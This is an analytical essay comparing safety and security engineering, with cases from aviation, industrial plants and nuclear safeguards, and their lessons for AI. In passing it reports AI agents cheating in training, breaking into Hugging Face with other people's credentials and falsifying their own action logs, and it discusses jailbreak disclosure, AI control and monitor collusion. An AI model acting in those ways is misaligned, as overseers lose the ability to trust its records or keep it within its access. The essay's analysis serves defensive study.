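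Some companies have tried to copy safety culture in their security work. After terrorists attacked the In Amenas gas plant in Algeria in 2013, Statoil, the Norwegian oil company that helped run it, investigated its own part in the events and named security culture as an important factor. In Bieder and Pettersen Gould's volume, the risk researcher Sissel Jore points out that Statoil defined security culture as a shared set of beliefs, attitudes and behaviours, which closely resembles the usual definition of safety culture. She asks what a just culture could mean when the person responsible intends harm, and whether teaching employees to suspect their colleagues would damage the trust that safety reporting needs.

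Jore cites a study of Norwegian petroleum companies in which about half used the term "security culture". Using the term did not seem to affect how companies organised their security, and those that rejected it found security culture hard to separate from safety culture. Norwegian rules require these companies to build a safety culture, so if security culture is part of safety culture, the rules require that too.

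Security practitioners share information about flaws through coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw in a product reports it privately to the maker, who has time to repair it before the details become public. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. If a flaw affects several makers, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can alert them all. Once the details are public, other engineers can learn from the flaw, as they would from an accident report. In *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), OpenAI adopted a policy of this kind for flaws it finds in other people's software.

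### The security mindset

In a 2008 essay, the security specialist Bruce Schneier illustrated the "security mindset" with a story about a toy ant farm he had opened with a friend. The farm came without ants, so the buyer filled in a card with an address and the company posted them. The friend was surprised that the company could send ants by post, but Schneier noticed that it would send live ants to anyone he named. He argued that engineers usually think about how to make something work, while security specialists think about how someone could make it fail.

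Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied the security mindset to AI. In a 2017 dialogue, he distinguished it from "ordinary paranoia", using the example of a website's password file. An ordinarily paranoid designer imagines a thief stealing the file and encrypts it, which leaves a key that the thief can also steal. A designer with the security mindset stores only a one-way scrambled version of each password. The site can still check what a user types, but the file contains no passwords to steal.

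Yudkowsky argues that a system powerful enough at pursuing its goals would find the gaps in its designers' assumptions even without hostility towards them. He therefore thinks it is safer for developers to build a system that does not look for ways around its controls than to add more controls to one that does. In password storage, the equivalent is scrambling the passwords instead of hiding a key.

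Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, objected in 2023 that computer security is unusually hard because intelligent attackers look for flaws, and that training a model involves no such attacker. The disagreement is over whether training itself can also find and exploit flaws. Nobody was attacking OpenAI's software-library exercise, but an agent still found a way to cheat, and training rewarded the cheating. This supports Yudkowsky's point about scoring rules, but it does not show that a trained model will look for weaknesses in everything around it, as an attacker would.

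### What "red teaming" means

Khlaaf gives "red teaming" as an example of a term that changed meaning when AI researchers borrowed it. In cybersecurity, a red team stages a realistic attack to test whether an organisation notices and responds. In AI, the term came to mean trying to get harmful output from a model, which the developer then corrects.

At the tank, a security red team might log in to the controller and time how long the night shift takes to notice. An AI red team might send the controller thousands of requests to see whether any makes it close the valve. A plant could pass either test and fail the other. Unlike probing the model's answers, a staged attack might have shown OpenAI beforehand that its on-call staff would let a test continue after an alert, as they did on 27 June.

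Khlaaf suggests calling AI red teaming "boundary testing" or "stress testing", since it looks for inputs at the edge of what a system can handle. These names suit a search for accidental failures. They fit less well when a tester keeps adapting a jailbreak until it works, because the tester is attacking a safeguard, and Qi and colleagues would call a successful jailbreak a security failure. AI red teaming has become more like red teaming in cybersecurity since Khlaaf wrote in 2023, but it still mostly tests models and not the people who oversee them.

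Gekker and colleagues consulted experts, who ranked specifications for high-quality red teaming second for cost-effectiveness among proposed AI security projects. Three of the paper's co-authors work for Irregular, which sells red teaming and might profit from such specifications. The paper discloses this, and the independent reviewers were told to look for bias.

### Reporting a flaw in an AI model

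A person who finds a flaw in an AI model often has to decide whether it concerns safety or security to know where to report it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and incident databases. OpenAI had one form for harmful content and another for vulnerabilities. Google's reward programme for security flaws accepted three of the company's four categories of prompt attack and sent reports of harmful content elsewhere.

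The same flaw may need several reports because each recipient asks for different information. The number of fields ranged from 7 on OpenAI's vulnerability form to 53 on MITRE's. Nine of the systems allowed public disclosure, but only three accepted anonymous reports, although protecting the reporter's identity is considered essential in aviation.

Security practitioners usually report a flaw by sending whatever reproduces it, which can also be dangerous. If a model generates sexual images of children, a researcher who attaches one as evidence may commit a crime. Only one of the 12 systems included guidance on such material.

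Piao, Li and Woods studied the vulnerability disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no established policy and only 18% mentioned AI risks. The policies most consistently accepted reports about data access, authorisation and the copying of models, which are similar to ordinary computer security problems. An earlier version of the study, *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025), cites a case in which even major providers responded slowly to a report about a flaw in language software.

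Researchers also face legal risks. The Federation of American Scientists reports that leading AI companies' terms of service prohibited independent safety research, and that over 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 asking for a "safe harbor", a promise not to punish good-faith testing. Researchers looking for flaws in traditional software already had such promises from companies and legal protections from the US Department of Justice. According to Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), a ban on reverse engineering or automatic data collection can unintentionally deter people from looking for flaws.

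In 2025, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* proposed three conventions from software security: evaluators should submit standard flaw reports, developers should run disclosure programmes and coordinate on flaws that affect several models, and developers should protect evaluators from legal action. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that connects organisations with people who look for flaws in their systems, published a safe harbor for AI research. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that organisations adopting it promise not to sue good-faith researchers and to support them if others sue them. The promise covers only systems the organisation owns or controls, so its value depends on which developers sign. Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* describes HackerOne's 2022 version for ordinary software as widely adopted.

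Longpre and colleagues built a tool that lets people describe a flaw once and can send the report to several developers and databases. It accepts flaws of every kind and classifies them as the reporter fills in the form. Its designers consulted 49 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (MIT AI Risk Initiative, 2026) describes the tool as a demo whose reports reach only a few organisations.

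Even well-run coordinated disclosure depends on the maker being able to repair the flaw before the details come out. Software makers usually can, but an AI developer may train a model to refuse one jailbreak and find that a reworded version still works. Rescorla writes in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (2026) that nobody yet knows how to remove the risk of misbehaviour entirely, and that the best current practice is to assume a model will misbehave and limit the damage. A 90-day deadline therefore gives a developer time to add a filter but doesn't ensure that publication will be harmless. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* also criticises developers for grading reports about their own models by criteria that outsiders can't see.

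### How separate are the two communities?

Qi and colleagues counted 299 uses of "safety" and five of "security" in the Llama 2 report, but these counts reflect only one company's vocabulary. Meta did consider attackers, since the same report describes red teaming by more than 350 people, including cybersecurity specialists. But it reported the result as a safety engineer would, as the number of successful prompts per person per hour, which fell from 1.8 to 0.45 for one model. A security specialist would also ask how much harm the remaining prompts could do once somebody shared them.

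Surveys of working engineers are rare. In Gleirscher and Nyokabi's survey, the 95 people who answered a question about contact between safety and security staff reported that the two groups rarely interact. The respondents volunteered through an online questionnaire, so they may not represent the profession. Earlier work by the same researchers found no computer security problems in more than 370 reports on aviation, automotive and railway incidents. There may have been no attacks, or investigators may not have looked for them, since many of the reports contained little information about subtle causes.

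According to *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security* (2019), safety and security staff often work in separate places, and security teams are much smaller than safety teams. A small security team may not be able to attend every meeting where safety engineers analyse a system, so its advice can be missing even when everyone wants it.

In Bieder and Pettersen Gould's volume, David Brooks and Michael Coole compare what the two professions expect their members to know. Both cover risk management, but safety specialists study accidents and effects on health, while security specialists study crime and its prevention. Brooks and Coole conclude that the professions are moving further apart. However, they compared workplace health and safety with corporate security, so their conclusion applies less to engineers who design aircraft controls or defend computer networks.

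Studies of divisions within AI research have mostly measured the one between AI safety and AI ethics, which covers matters such as bias and fairness, rather than the one between safety and security. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg, 2025) analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that over 80% of collaborations stayed within one of the two fields. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) found that 95.4% of papers did not engage with the other field, though many papers on narrow technical problems would have no reason to. These results show that AI research can split into separate groups, but not that safety and security researchers have done so.

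*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) offers some evidence against a sharp split between safety and security work. It mapped which terms appear together in AI safety papers and found adversarial training, a defence against attackers, grouped with methods for handling unusual data.

The evidence about AI laboratories is only anecdotal. OpenAI's new rule for serious alerts lists the safety, security and research teams separately, which suggests that they are distinct groups but doesn't show how often they work together. Todd La Porte, a political scientist writing in the same volume as Brooks and Coole, expects relations between safety and security staff to depend on which function an organisation established first. Security came first at weapons laboratories, so safety staff there have to fit into existing secrecy rules, whereas at NASA security staff are the newcomers. La Porte offers this as a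 guide for future research and acknowledges that detailed field studies are scarce.

### Complaints and replies

Security specialists complain that safety teams test against cooperative users and then overstate the results. Safety specialists can reply that most users are cooperative, and that treating them as attackers also causes harm. Rescorla notes that chatbots sometimes refuse innocent requests, which encourages users to try again. A person who rewords an innocent question five times may look like someone attempting a jailbreak, and a system that suspends accounts after repeated refusals could suspend both.

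Khlaaf objects that AI researchers use security scoring methods for harms they were not designed to measure. She cites research that finds the scores from one such method, DREAD, subjective. DREAD also rates individual vulnerabilities, whereas bias in a hiring model may come from the whole system. A security practitioner could fairly reply that Khlaaf's own ratings of severity and likelihood also depend on judgement when nobody has data, but this would not answer her point that the scores measure the wrong thing.

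Leveson, who also contributed to the volume, complains that security specialists concentrate on protecting information and keeping intruders out, although keeping them out has proved virtually impossible. Her example is Stuxnet, a worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges by making them spin too fast. A mechanical speed limiter would have protected them whether the command came from a worm or a confused operator, so she would analyse both causes together. Security practitioners can accept the limiter and still object that it leaves part of their work undone, because it would not have shown how the worm got in, what else it had infected or what its makers would try next.

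## Conflicts and synergies between safety and security measures

Leveson's mechanical speed limiter would protect a centrifuge from both a worm and a confused operator. Other measures reduce one danger and increase the other. For example, a password on the pressure tank's emergency shutdown keeps out an intruder, but when the pressure is rising, it delays a worker who has forgotten it.

### Four relations

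Engineers who study industrial plants sort the relations between safety and security measures into four types. *A Model-based Approach to Interdependency between Safety and Security in ICS* (Li and Hankin, 2015) credits this classification to *Modeling safety and security interdependencies with BDMP* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Bouissou, 2010).

| Relation | Meaning | At the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional dependency | Safety requires security, or the reverse | The relief valve opens at 10 bar only if no intruder has rewritten the limit |
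| Mutual reinforcement | Measures for one also help the other | A log of changes to the limit exposes both intruders and careless fitters |
| Antagonism | The two make conflicting demands | The password on the emergency shutdown |
| Independence | Neither affects the other | Guard rails around the tank, and encryption of the payroll |

Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues (2021) point out in *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* that reinforcement between safety and security measures may work in only one direction. A fence to keep thieves out also keeps visitors away from a tank, but a railing to protect visitors would not stop a thief.

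Researchers have studied conflicts between safety and security more than synergies. *From antagonisms to synergies* (2025), a review of 213 publications, found that few of them analysed synergies and that far more studied how security affects safety than the reverse. The literature may therefore make safety and security look more opposed than they are.

### Locked doors

The standard example of antagonism is a locked door, which keeps out burglars but traps people in a fire. Kolb and colleagues wrote a formal model that required the door to open during a fire and stay shut during a burglary. These requirements were consistent only if a fire and a burglary never happened at the same time, an assumption the researchers considered unrealistic.

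Safety and security can conflict in an electric lock when the power fails. A "fail-safe" lock opens so that people can escape, but a burglar can get in by cutting the power. A "fail-secure" lock stays shut. Computer security specialists use "fail-safe" almost in reverse. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder used "fail-safe defaults" to mean that a computer should refuse access unless somebody has granted it.

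A push bar resolves most of the conflict by letting people open the door from the inside while it stays locked from the outside. This works because people fleeing a fire are inside and burglars are usually outside.

Cockpit doors rely on a similar assumption. Airlines strengthened them after the hijackings of September 2001. On an Airbus A320, cabin crew can enter an emergency code that opens the door after a delay unless a pilot blocks the request with a switch. The code lets crew in if the pilots have fallen unconscious, and the switch keeps out a hijacker who has obtained the code.

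On Germanwings flight 9525 in March 2015, the co-pilot refused entry to the cockpit while he was crashing the aircraft. According to *D-AIPX Final Report Presentation* (2016), by the BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, the captain left the cockpit at 9:30:24, and 29 seconds later the co-pilot set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. The buzzer requesting access sounded at 9:34:31. About a minute later somebody began knocking on the door and continued for three and a half minutes. The BEA concluded that the door's resistance to intruders made it impossible to enter the cockpit before the aircraft hit the ground, killing all 150 people on board.

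The BEA nevertheless recommended no change to the door. According to Euronews (2016), it believed that no system can prevent threats from both inside and outside the cockpit. The European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had instead recommended that two authorised people be in the cockpit at all times. According to FlightGlobal, EASA's task force saw no need to change the locks immediately because it thought this rule could reduce the risk of someone misusing them.

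The two-person rule created its own conflict. DW reports that the German airlines' association dropped it, arguing that opening the cockpit door more often and letting more people in would make it easier for attackers to force their way in. EASA recommended the rule, then let each airline decide based on its own risk evaluation, and later reinstated the recommendation. Both dangers are so rare that accident statistics are little help in deciding which one to guard against.

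### The attack on a safety system

In 2017 attackers installed malicious software, now called Triton, on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers were there to shut down the process if it became dangerous. An attacker who disables them can then create a danger, such as too much pressure in a tank, without triggering a shutdown. The controllers had a physical key switch to prevent reprogramming, but somebody had left it in the position that allowed changes.

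The plant's safety depended on its security, but a safety measure also helped expose the attack. The controllers ran their program on redundant processors and compared the processors to guard against one failing. FireEye, the security firm that investigated, reported that the altered code failed this comparison and that the controllers shut the process down. The attackers had apparently made a mistake. Identical working code on every processor would probably have passed the comparison.

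Lisova, Šljivo and Čaušević write in *Safety and Security Co-Analyses* that a connected safety-critical system is not safe if it is not secure. This holds for the parts an attacker can reach, but a spring-loaded relief valve with no electronics would still open at its set pressure even if an intruder had taken over every computer on the site.

### Outside scrutiny against protection of weights

An AI developer who wants outsiders to check a model has to give them access to something that thieves want. Researchers can test a model's answers through an ordinary user account, but to study its internal activity they normally need the weights or detailed records of that activity. Heidari and colleagues worked on open-weight models, which anyone can download.

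Each person with access to a model's weights adds some insider risk. If each has a one-in-1,000 chance of leaking them in a year, giving access to 50 outside researchers adds about a 5% chance of a leak each year.

A limit on outgoing data, such as the one the draft standard for level 5 security proposes, also restricts research that requires exporting records of a model's internal computations. Suppose a model produces a million two-byte internal numbers for each word it processes. A 1,000-word conversation then yields 2 gigabytes, and 500 conversations yield a terabyte, as much as the weights in the earlier example. Sending that terabyte over the same one-megabit-per-second connection would take 93 days.

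The researchers could instead send their program to the developer, run it where the weights are stored and take away only the result. A simple detector made of 10,000 numbers is 20 kilobytes, which the connection can carry in under a second. But the developer has to check that the program does not smuggle anything out, and so learns what the researchers are looking for, which is a problem if they are looking for evidence against the developer. Independent investigators who work on the developer's premises, like those who spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in, need fewer copies of sensitive material but depend on the company to admit them.

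### Refusals that also block defenders

Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same work whether the goal is to repair it or exploit it, so a model that refuses to look for flaws refuses defenders as well as attackers. In September 2026 OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities.

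Even an accurate filter can block mostly innocent people if attackers are rare. Suppose a million people ask a model for help with computer security, of whom 1,000 are attackers. A filter that blocks 99% of attackers and 5% of everyone else would block 990 attackers and 49,950 others. About 98% of the people blocked would have meant no harm.

The filter may still be justified, because one attacker may do more damage than thousands of refusals. Whether it is justified depends on what the blocked people do next. An attacker may switch to a less restricted model, while a hospital's only security specialist may not have time to look for one. In that case, the filter hinders defenders more than attackers.

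Developers can reduce the conflict by checking who users are as well as what they request. OpenAI plans to widen access to Astra's cyber features through a programme called Daybreak. But vetting favours large, established organisations over the volunteers who maintain much of the world's free software, and it gives attackers a reason to steal approved accounts.

### Obedience against resistance to misuse

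Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that making advanced AI obedient could reduce the risk of catastrophe from misalignment but increase the risk from misuse. They consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as hypothetical AI that does every kind of intellectual work much better than humans, and call it aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want.

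A misaligned AGI might try to disempower humanity, because power and resources are useful for almost any goal. An aligned AGI would be less likely to do this, but it would serve whoever controlled it, including a would-be dictator. Misuse on that scale seems to require alignment, since nobody can carry out a plan with a system that does not reliably follow the plan.

Some critics of the claim about misaligned AGI doubt that extreme power would serve most goals better than moderate power, given how hard it is to obtain. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that obtaining it would be easy for a system far superior to humans, and that extreme power or resources would probably serve many open-ended goals, such as maximising pleasure, better than moderate amounts. Other critics expect an AGI to act on competing habits learned in training rather than steadily pursue one goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum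 and Dung reply that such a system could probably still plan, and that training selects useful habits, which may include acquiring power. Both replies depend on how capable the system is. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung claim only that the argument is credible, not that it is established.

They conclude that the size of the trade-off depends on the circumstances. Developers could in principle align a system without making it easier to misuse, but many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse.

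The tank's controller shows why this is difficult. A perfectly obedient controller will overfill the tank if a dismissed worker tells it to. The developer can train it to refuse dangerous instructions, but if it misjudges what is dangerous, it may then refuse a manager who is trying to correct it. Limits outside the model, such as a relief valve, avoid this problem because they work regardless of what the controller has learned. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung likewise recommend robustness, good governance and "AI control", meaning measures that limit the harm a model can do even if it is misaligned.

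### Stored logs against confidentiality

Developers keep records of conversations to detect misuse and investigate incidents, but anyone who steals the records can read what users said. Deleting the records sooner reduces this risk but also destroys evidence that investigators may need.

A short retention limit could have destroyed evidence about the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI traced the break-in to its own agents on 20 July, 69 days after one of them posted the 12 May request for help. If OpenAI had deleted transcripts after 30 days, investigators could not have traced the behaviour back that far. These transcripts came from tests, though, and contained no customer conversations.

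A developer can keep most records briefly and suspicious ones for longer. For a service with a billion conversations a day, keeping everything for two years means storing 730 billion conversations. If the developer keeps everything for 30 days and uses a filter to select the most suspicious one in 1,000 to keep for two years, the total is about 31 billion. However, after 30 days the developer loses its records of any misuse campaign that the filter missed.

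### Adversarial training against ordinary performance

Adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs altered to make it fail, often makes the model worse at unaltered inputs. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2018) measured this on a standard collection of small photographs in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Their normally trained model classified 95.2% of unaltered photographs correctly, but 3.5% when an attacker could slightly change every pixel. After adversarial training, it scored 87.3% on unaltered photographs and 45.8% under attack.

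Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved in a simplified case that a trade-off between accuracy and robustness can be unavoidable. The same case can describe a filter for scam messages. Suppose half of all messages are scams. The age of the sender's account correctly indicates whether a message is a scam 95% of the time, and nobody can fake it. The wording is correct almost every time, but an attacker can rewrite it to indicate the opposite.

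A filter that looks only at the account's age is right 95% of the time, with or without an attacker. A filter that is right 99% of the time in ordinary use has to follow the wording in most cases where the two clues disagree. Those cases make up 5% of ordinary messages, and the filter can afford to be wrong about 1% of all messages, so it can go against the wording in at most a fifth of them. When an attacker rewrites every message, the clues disagree 95% of the time and the wording is always misleading. The filter is then right at most

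0.95 × 0.2 = 19%

of the time. It still does better overall than the age-only filter if attackers rewrite fewer than about 5% of messages.

Changes that help against attackers sometimes also help against accidents. Qi and colleagues cite a study of image classifiers by Hendrycks and Dietterich, in which a defence made a model much more reliable on accidentally corrupted pictures even though attackers had already learned to get around it.

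### Measures that hold against thieves and models

Some of the most useful protections for AI work regardless of who the adversary is. A login that works for only one task and expires when the task ends is of little use to a thief who copies it or an agent that finds it. Such logins would have limited the agents that got into Hugging Face with other people's credentials. The limits on outgoing data in the level 5 draft also work against both thieves and agents.

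Logs also help against both safety and security failures, if the people and programs they record cannot alter them. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified entries in the records of their own actions, so a developer needs a second copy that agents can't write to. That copy would also hinder a human administrator trying to hide something.

Safety and security measures overlap less when a developer uses its own models to run the defences. When the threat is an outside thief, the developer can trust a model that reviews logs or approves access requests much as it would trust an employee. But if that model is monitoring a copy of itself, the two may share the same misaligned goal.

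Protecting the weights is a conditional dependency for almost every safeguard on a deployed model. A thief who runs a stolen copy leaves behind the developer's filters, account checks and monitoring, and can retrain the copy to stop refusing. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of obtaining a stolen copy, and that otherwise the safeguards stop him 99% of the time. His chance of getting what he wants is

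(0.05 × 1) + (0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 6%.

Improving the safeguards until they stop an attacker 99.9% of the time only lowers his overall chance of success to about 5.1%, while halving the chance of theft lowers it to about 3.5%. This calculation assumes that he has the computers to run the model and cannot download an equally capable open-weight one. If he can, protecting these weights does little to stop him.

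### Analysing both together

Engineers have developed "co-engineering" methods that analyze accidents and attacks together. The simplest of these extend the fault tree. Attack trees, which security specialists adopted in the 1990s, use the same kind of diagram to show how small steps combine into a successful attack. *Cross-fertilization between safety and security engineering* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Bouissou, 2013) surveys many methods that each field has borrowed from the other.

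Although the diagrams look alike, the arithmetic differs. Suppose there are two independent ways for a lock to fail, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2. In a fault tree, the probability that at least one occurs is

0.3 + 0.2 − (0.3 × 0.2) = 0.44.

If the numbers are instead the chances of successfully forcing or picking the lock, an attack tree usually takes the larger, 0.3, because the attacker chooses the better method. An attacker with time to try both again has a 0.44 chance of success. An engineer who joins the two kinds of tree must decide which rule applies at each branch.

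Several methods go further and treat an attack as one more cause of failure:

- **Shared models.** SESAME Project's *Safety-Security Co-Engineering Framework* (2022), written for groups of robots, classifies a security violation as a type of failure, so that it can appear anywhere in the analysis that a broken part could.
- **Shared rankings.** *Safety and Security Interactions Modeling Using the BDMP Formalism* ranks the risks to a pipeline together, whether accidental or malicious, to help engineers choose when requirements conflict.
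- **Scores for conflict.** Li and Hankin list desirable and undesirable conditions for safety and for security, then count how many of each a design meets. A change that raises one score and lowers the other is a conflict. In their hypothetical pipeline, a security patch accidentally blocks the backup that should act when an attacker has jammed the main connections.

Li and Hankin's count reveals conflicts but gives little information about their importance. Unless the engineer adds weights, blocking an emergency shutdown lowers the safety score as much as a minor inconvenience does.

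Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts with how a system is controlled rather than with component failures. Engineers decide which losses they want to prevent, map who or what controls each process, and ask how each control action could lead to a loss. A controller might fail to give a command, give it when it is dangerous, give it at the wrong time, or stop it too soon. STPA-Sec, an extension for security, adds deliberate causes, such as an intruder forging a sensor reading. With STPA-SafeSec, engineers identify safety and security constraints together, which can expose conflicts between them.

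Kolb and colleagues compared 14 approaches to analyzing safety and security together and found that none added new tools for describing how the two interact. Only five could represent all four relations between them. Most of the published examples were small, and experts still had to carry out STPA-SafeSec by hand. Kolb and colleagues concluded that the interactions are "still ill-understood". The SESAME project cites a review that found no algorithms for resolving conflicts once engineers have identified them.

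*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies STPA to a published safety argument for an AI agent that might deliberately work against its developer. Mylius found that the method could identify causes that a less structured analysis might miss. The analysis was done only on paper, so it does not show that the method would have prevented an incident.

The test that led to the Hugging Face break-in shows what an STPA-Sec analysis might look for. The loss is harm to an outside company, and the control action is stopping the test. The on-call staff could fail to stop it if they misjudged an alert, as they did on 27 June, if no alert covered the service the agents were using, or if an agent had falsified the record that should have triggered an alert. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule deals with misjudged alerts, and keeping records that agents can't alter deals with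 falsification.

Engineers would also apply the same analysis to the new rule. If a doubtful alert can pause a training run, an intruder or an agent that can set off alerts can stop the company's work, much as a burglar can open a fail-safe lock by cutting the power. Engineers would therefore need to control who can trigger an alert without making it harder for a real one to get through.

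## Nuclear safety, security and safeguards as a model for AI

The nuclear industry has a third field beside safety and security, called safeguards, because a government that owns a reactor may want nuclear weapons. Methods that analyse accidents and attacks together usually don't cover this case, because they assume that a plant's owner wants to prevent both. Several researchers have proposed copying the three-field arrangement for AI.

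### Accidents, thieves and governments

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, works on nuclear safety, security and safeguards. *The Interface Between Safety and Security at Nuclear Power Plants* (INSAG-24, 2010), a report by its safety advisers, distinguishes the three. Safety aims to prevent accidents, and security aims to prevent theft, sabotage and other malicious acts. Safeguards are the inspections and accounting used to check whether a state is diverting nuclear material to weapons.

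The intent criterion separates nuclear safety from nuclear security. Safeguards also concern deliberate acts, but the suspect is the state, which writes the safety rules and vets the guards. Those guards can stop a thief, but they would let their own government remove nuclear material.

| | Safety | Security | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards against | Accidents | Thieves and saboteurs | The state that holds the material |
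| Main treaty | Convention on Nuclear Safety | Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, and its amendment | Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), through an agreement between the state and the IAEA |
| Who inspects | National regulator | National regulator, often with help from police and intelligence agencies | IAEA inspectors |
| Information | Open as a rule | Restricted as a rule | Declared to the IAEA, which reports its conclusions every year |

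The Convention on Nuclear Safety leaves inspection to each country, and governments review one another's reports. The 1980 convention on physical protection mainly covered nuclear material in international transport. An amendment adopted in 2005 extended it to sabotage and to material and plants inside a country.

INSAG-24 gives operators the main responsibility for both safety and security, but their responsibility for security extends only to the design basis threat, the attacker that the state tells them to plan for. The state has to deal with stronger attackers. The report also allows exceptions to the rules on secrecy. Details of a safety study should stay secret if they show how a few failures could combine to release radiation, because they would be useful to a terrorist. Governments may also need to publish some general information about security to keep the public informed.

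The NPT, in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states, defined as those that exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member must accept safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. The five accept inspections voluntarily, and the IAEA chooses from a list of facilities that each offers. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, accept safeguards on particular items, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports.

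### How inspectors account for plutonium

Inspectors divide a plant into material balance areas, where they can measure everything that enters, leaves or stays. In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA (2022) defines the "material unaccounted for" over a period as

MUF = (*P*<sub>B</sub> + *X* − *Y*) − *P*<sub>E</sub>,

where *P*<sub>B</sub> is the stock at the beginning, *X* is what came in, *Y* is what went out and *P*<sub>E</sub> is the stock at the end. Suppose a plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel starts the year with 50 kg, takes in 800 kg and ships 790 kg. Its books show 60 kg. If inspectors find 55 kg, the MUF is 5 kg.

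The 5 kg shortfall could be measurement error rather than theft, because plutonium in liquids and powders is hard to measure exactly. The IAEA expects a standard error of about 1% when closing the balance of such a plant, which is 8 kg here. A plant that had lost nothing would therefore show a shortfall of 8 kg or more about one year in six.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines a "significant quantity" of nuclear material as the approximate amount from which it can't rule out someone making a bomb, allowing for losses during manufacture. For plutonium, this is eight kilograms. For uranium, it depends on enrichment, the share of uranium-235.

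| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated time to make metal bomb parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium in pure compounds, such as oxide | 8 kg | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium in used fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium metal (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

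The conversion times assume that the state has already built the factories, tested the processes and made the bomb's other parts. The IAEA bases its timeliness goals on these times because inspectors want to discover that a state has taken material before it can finish the nuclear parts. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the IAEA's rule that the time allowed for detection should roughly match the conversion time. If inspectors visited a store of plutonium oxide every 30 days, a state that removed 8 kg the day after a visit could finish the nuclear parts before the next visit.

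Frequent checks also make a sudden removal easier to detect. If the plant closes its balance monthly and the error is still 1% of what passed through, the standard error falls to about 0.7 kg, and a missing 8 kg is easy to detect. A state could instead take 0.7 kg a month, which would look like ordinary error in each balance. The IAEA calls this "protracted diversion" and looks for it by evaluating balances over longer periods.

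Besides measuring nuclear material, inspectors put seals on containers and install cameras so that they can tell whether anyone has moved material between visits. This method is called containment and surveillance. Inspectors also have to expect attempts to deceive them. The IAEA's glossary lists falsified records, dummy fuel assemblies, and material borrowed from another plant for the day of the inspection.

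In the early 1990s the IAEA found undeclared nuclear material at undeclared sites in some states whose declared plants it had been inspecting. It had mostly checked whether states' declarations were correct, and now it also had to check whether they were complete. States that accept an additional protocol adopted in 1997 give inspectors more information and wider access. The IAEA says it can offer credible assurance but not certainty.

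### Where nuclear safety and security meet

The IAEA's *New Publication* describes INSAG-24, which appeared 53 years after the agency was founded, as its first publication on safety and security together. According to INSAG-24, the security regime was far less developed than the safety regime.

The advisers also gave examples of how safety and security can reinforce each other or conflict. A reactor must stay safe even if one set of safety equipment fails, so a saboteur has to destroy several targets. This helps less if one computer commands all the equipment, as in the pressure tank example. But guards may take up positions from which their fire could hit safety equipment. The advisers recommended a single management structure at each site and joint exercises in which, for example, intruders try to cause an accident. They also recommended that security forces consult the operator before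 acting on the site.

INSAG-24 also presumes that the acceptable risk is the same whether an accident or an attack releases radiation. This is hard to put into practice because, as INSAG-24 notes, probabilistic methods are difficult to apply to security.

The agency's safety advisers wrote INSAG-24 with help from its security advisers. INSAG-24's successor (IAEA, 2023) is a joint report by the two groups, and its foreword cites the 2011 Fukushima accident as a reason for re-examining safety. The IAEA's *Regulatory Oversight of the Interfaces between Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Security* (2024) describes practices for regulators. INSAG-24 leaves out safeguards because they seldom affect safety at power plants. At AI companies, inspections would affect security directly because inspectors might need access to model weights.

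### The same scheme applied to AI

Nuclear safety corresponds to preventing AI accidents, such as a chatbot giving wrong medical advice, and most people would put misalignment in this category too. Nuclear security corresponds to preventing the theft of model weights. Safeguards would correspond to checking that states or companies keep to agreed rules, such as limits on the size of the models they train or tests a model must pass before release.

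The nuclear model fits misuse by customers less well. A nuclear power company sells electricity, which nobody can turn into a bomb, and keeps the dangerous material on its site. An AI company sells access to the capability that worries people, so its ordinary customers pose a security problem that a power company's do not.

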